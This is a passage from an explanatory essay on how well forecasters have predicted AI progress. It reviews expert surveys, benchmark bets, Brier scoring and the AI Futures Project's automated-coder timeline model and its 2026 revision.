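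A fixed list of milestones prevents later forecasts from moving because someone has quietly changed the definition. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for "weak" and "strong" AGI have shortened from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025. Different people joining the site could explain some of that change, but probably not most of it.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, sets a more demanding standard. It regularly surveys a panel that includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI as a commercially available system that could beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system had to cost no more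 than five times as much to run as human labour. It would be compared with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard can't rise as jobs change. OpenAI's charter doesn't rule out such a rise.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Panellists then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it did. The median estimate was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

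Multiplying 80% by 50% gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. For the overall chance to be 50%, the conditional forecast must be 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This date is approximate because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people.

The demanding definition explains only part of the late date. HLMI is even harder to achieve, because it includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people, yet the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 forecast it for 2042. A consistent forecaster should expect the institute's version of AGI no later than HLMI, apart from any time needed to sell the system and persuade the panel. The difference must therefore come partly from who answered and how the question shaped their thinking.

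### Forecasts that came true too early

Forecasts of single milestones are easier to check. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 13% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by mid-2025. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* reports that Google's Minerva model reached 50% by June 2022, nearly the score they had expected three years later. But on another benchmark, which measures how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures, AI improved less than they had predicted.

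Forecasters also underestimated AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Paul Christiano expected AI to progress fairly smoothly, while Eliezer Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps more likely, and they looked for an event that would distinguish their views. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and AI experts at 8.6%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores, each with a system that had solved five of the six problems. Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the contest's hardest problem at 4%, and neither system solved it.

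The Forecasting Research Institute's later panels have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

In the 2026 survey, experts forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

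The experts' longer-term forecast is hard to reconcile with their shorter-term one. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means the horizon doubles about every seven months, and at that rate it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. Yet the median expert gave only a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

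The largest error may concern unsolved mathematics. Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to take another 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI announced a proof for one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. If the proof holds up, the forecast was 24 years too late.

### Forecasts that came true late

People tend to remember the milestones that surprised them, so these examples may exaggerate how cautious forecasters have been. The narrow tasks in the 2016 AI Impacts survey are a fairer test, because researchers fixed the whole list in advance. In a February 2023 blog post, the research organisation Rethink Priorities checked 32 of them. It added up the experts' probabilities to estimate that they had expected about nine to be feasible by then, and it judged that ten were.

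The total was nearly right, but the experts were less good at predicting *which* tasks. They had thought eight of the 32 more likely than not, and AI had managed four of those:

| | Done by February 2023 | Not done |
|---|---|---|
| Experts gave at least even odds | Win at poker, answer factual questions, sort long lists, group unfamiliar objects | Win at *StarCraft II*, win at *Angry Birds*, learn Atari games in 20 minutes, fold laundry |
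| Experts gave less than even odds | Write simple Python code, transcribe speech, answer open-ended questions, and three others | 18 tasks |

The experts had given AI a 50% chance of reaching the *Angry Birds* milestone by 2020 and a 90% chance by 2022. They expected AI to take ten years to write good Python code, but it took less than seven. In general, AI progressed faster than they expected in text and programming and more slowly in games and robotics.

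The post uses a Brier score to grade the forecasts. For *N* forecasts, with *p* as the stated probability and *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29), so they had no strong bias towards optimism or pessimism.

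But 0.21 isn't an impressive score. Ten of the 32 tasks were achieved, so someone who knew nothing about how the tasks differed could have scored the same by giving each a 31% chance. Nobody could have known in 2016 that 31% was right, and the post's method of rounding probabilities down probably made the experts' score a little worse. Still, the score is better evidence that the experts judged the overall pace well than that they knew which tasks would be achieved.

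A commenter on the post points out that the 2022 survey looks much worse. Respondents predicted that several tasks were still about five years away, and ChatGPT did some of them within months. AI had clearly done at least one of the tasks before the survey. The commenter suspects that the 2016 group was simply lucky.

Some of these verdicts are also debatable. The post's author first counted *StarCraft II* as a success because DeepMind's program had beaten many professionals, then changed his mind because it had not clearly beaten the best players. Whether a forecast about a single game was right can depend on which players the program is compared with, and verdicts on AGI can depend on the comparison group in the same way.

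### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, models a sequence of milestones in which reaching each one speeds up progress to the next, rather than asking people for a date for AGI. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with an "automated coder", which can do all the programming at an AI company, and goes on to superintelligence.

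In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say an automated coder exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Such a system needn't be able to practise law or teach a class. It matters because AI research depends heavily on programming, so automating programming should speed up the research, which should then produce systems with wider abilities.

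To estimate the date, they first look at how much AI already speeds up programmers. A speed-up of 2 means that work takes half as long. They assume that the part above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

$$U(t)=1+(U_0-1)\,2^{t/d}$$

*U*₀ is the speed-up today, *d* is the doubling time in months, and *U*(*t*) is the speed-up after *t* months. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This gives May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time shows which of them matter:

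| Change | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current speed-up of 4 | September 2027 |
| Current speed-up of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Speed-up of 32 needed | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of ten months | March 2030 |

The definition of an automated coder makes little difference to this forecast. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 adds only about four months, while making the doubling time twice as long adds nearly two years.

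The evidence for the doubling time is weak. It comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of 1.25 times and, seven months later, of 4 times. Such reports can be unreliable. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Lifland and colleagues reply that exaggeration would distort the growth rate only if employees exaggerated more in the later survey. That is right, but they may well have done so, because people who no longer program without AI have less and less idea how long the work would otherwise take.

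Forecasters can also estimate the date from time horizons or company revenue, and all three methods agree fairly closely, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. But they combine the methods using their own judgement, and their overall forecasts differed a good deal. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance to a date after October 2070.

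These dates have moved often, and in both directions. The December 2025 model put the automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes this partly to a change in the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, which he lowered from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The change may be sensible, but a reader who looked only at the dates would not know that part of the shift came from lowering the requirement.

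### The revision of November 2026

The biggest change followed METR's report on Anthropic, in which METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the company's roughly twofold acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

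They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their calculations give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Once it exists, a company would be better off with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI would meet many of the definitions of AGI discussed earlier.

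A result that a model gave less than a 4% chance is a good reason to doubt the model, but also a reason to check the result. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The earliest of the group's dates, February 2027, comes from treating the 1.7 figure as known. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but outsiders still can't see the redacted evidence. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is among those most alarmed, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

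Other forecasters moved less. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complains that people shouldn't have needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. His complaint is close to Carlsmith's argument about predictable updating. It is a fair criticism of anyone who had expected roughly what METR reported, but less fair to Lifland and colleagues, who had written in August that they did not expect it.

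### Whether coding leads to general ability

Even if a forecast of an automated coder proves correct, wider ability may not follow. A computer can check a program much more easily than it can check a choice of what to research next. If automated coders sped up only the parts of research that were already going quickly, researchers' judgement and the supply of computing power would limit progress.

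The AI Futures group accounts for this by forecasting coding and research separately. Its forecasting models include "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, and one of its simpler calculations extends the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line. That calculation requires a score for an AI system's taste, which nobody can measure as reliably as whether the system passes a software test.

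*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028, but it also notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. Naam argues that forecasts like those of the AI Futures Project are biased because they rely on benchmarks, which favor tasks neat enough to score mechanically. He still says these forecasters' predictions have often been "stunningly accurate".

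Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance that such a system would lead to AGI within two more years. They should give that route to AGI a 35% chance. If the coder arrives on time, their estimate should rise to 50%. Most of the dispute about AI timelines is now over how likely an automated coder is to lead quickly to AGI, and better forecasts of coding progress won't settle that.

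### Whether good short-term forecasters know more about AGI

The most direct evidence suggests that forecasters' accuracy on recent milestones is little help in deciding whose AGI predictions to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well on questions about 2025. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

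This doesn't show that the groups are equally knowledgeable about AGI. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores next year and still disagree about what those scores will lead to. Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031 when he discussed the question with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. If both views predict roughly the same results for 2025, no one can use those results to determine which view is right.

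The Forecasting Research Institute's findings are harder for its own panel to dismiss, because the experts have repeatedly underestimated AI. Someone who expected AI to score 33% on the programming benchmark in 2030, and saw it happen years earlier, should reconsider any date for AGI that relied on that forecast. But there is no simple correction, such as subtracting four years from 2050. Panellists have good reason to move a late date if they chose it because they thought benchmarks would improve slowly, but much less reason if they chose it because they doubt that benchmarks measure real work.

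Nobody can check long-range forecasts of AGI directly, because none of the forecast dates has arrived. Sarma and colleagues consider this one of the field's main weaknesses. The Rethink Priorities post found no evidence on whether people who forecast well in the short term also forecast well in the long term.

Forecasters can still learn from near-term events on which their views disagree, as Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find. Yudkowsky gave AI at least twice the chance that Christiano did of winning an Olympiad gold by 2025. After AI won one, someone who had considered the two views equally likely should have raised their probability for Yudkowsky's to at least 67%. That modest change is more about how suddenly AI improves than about when AGI will arrive.

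The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a much stronger test. Suppose its supporters give it a 60% chance and people who expect AGI to take decades give it 5%. A reader who starts out thinking the two views equally likely should give the supporters' view about 92% if the forecast comes true and about 30% if it doesn't, so a miss would be far from a refutation. If companies or governments slow development before then, the forecast won't have been tested, because it assumed they wouldn't.
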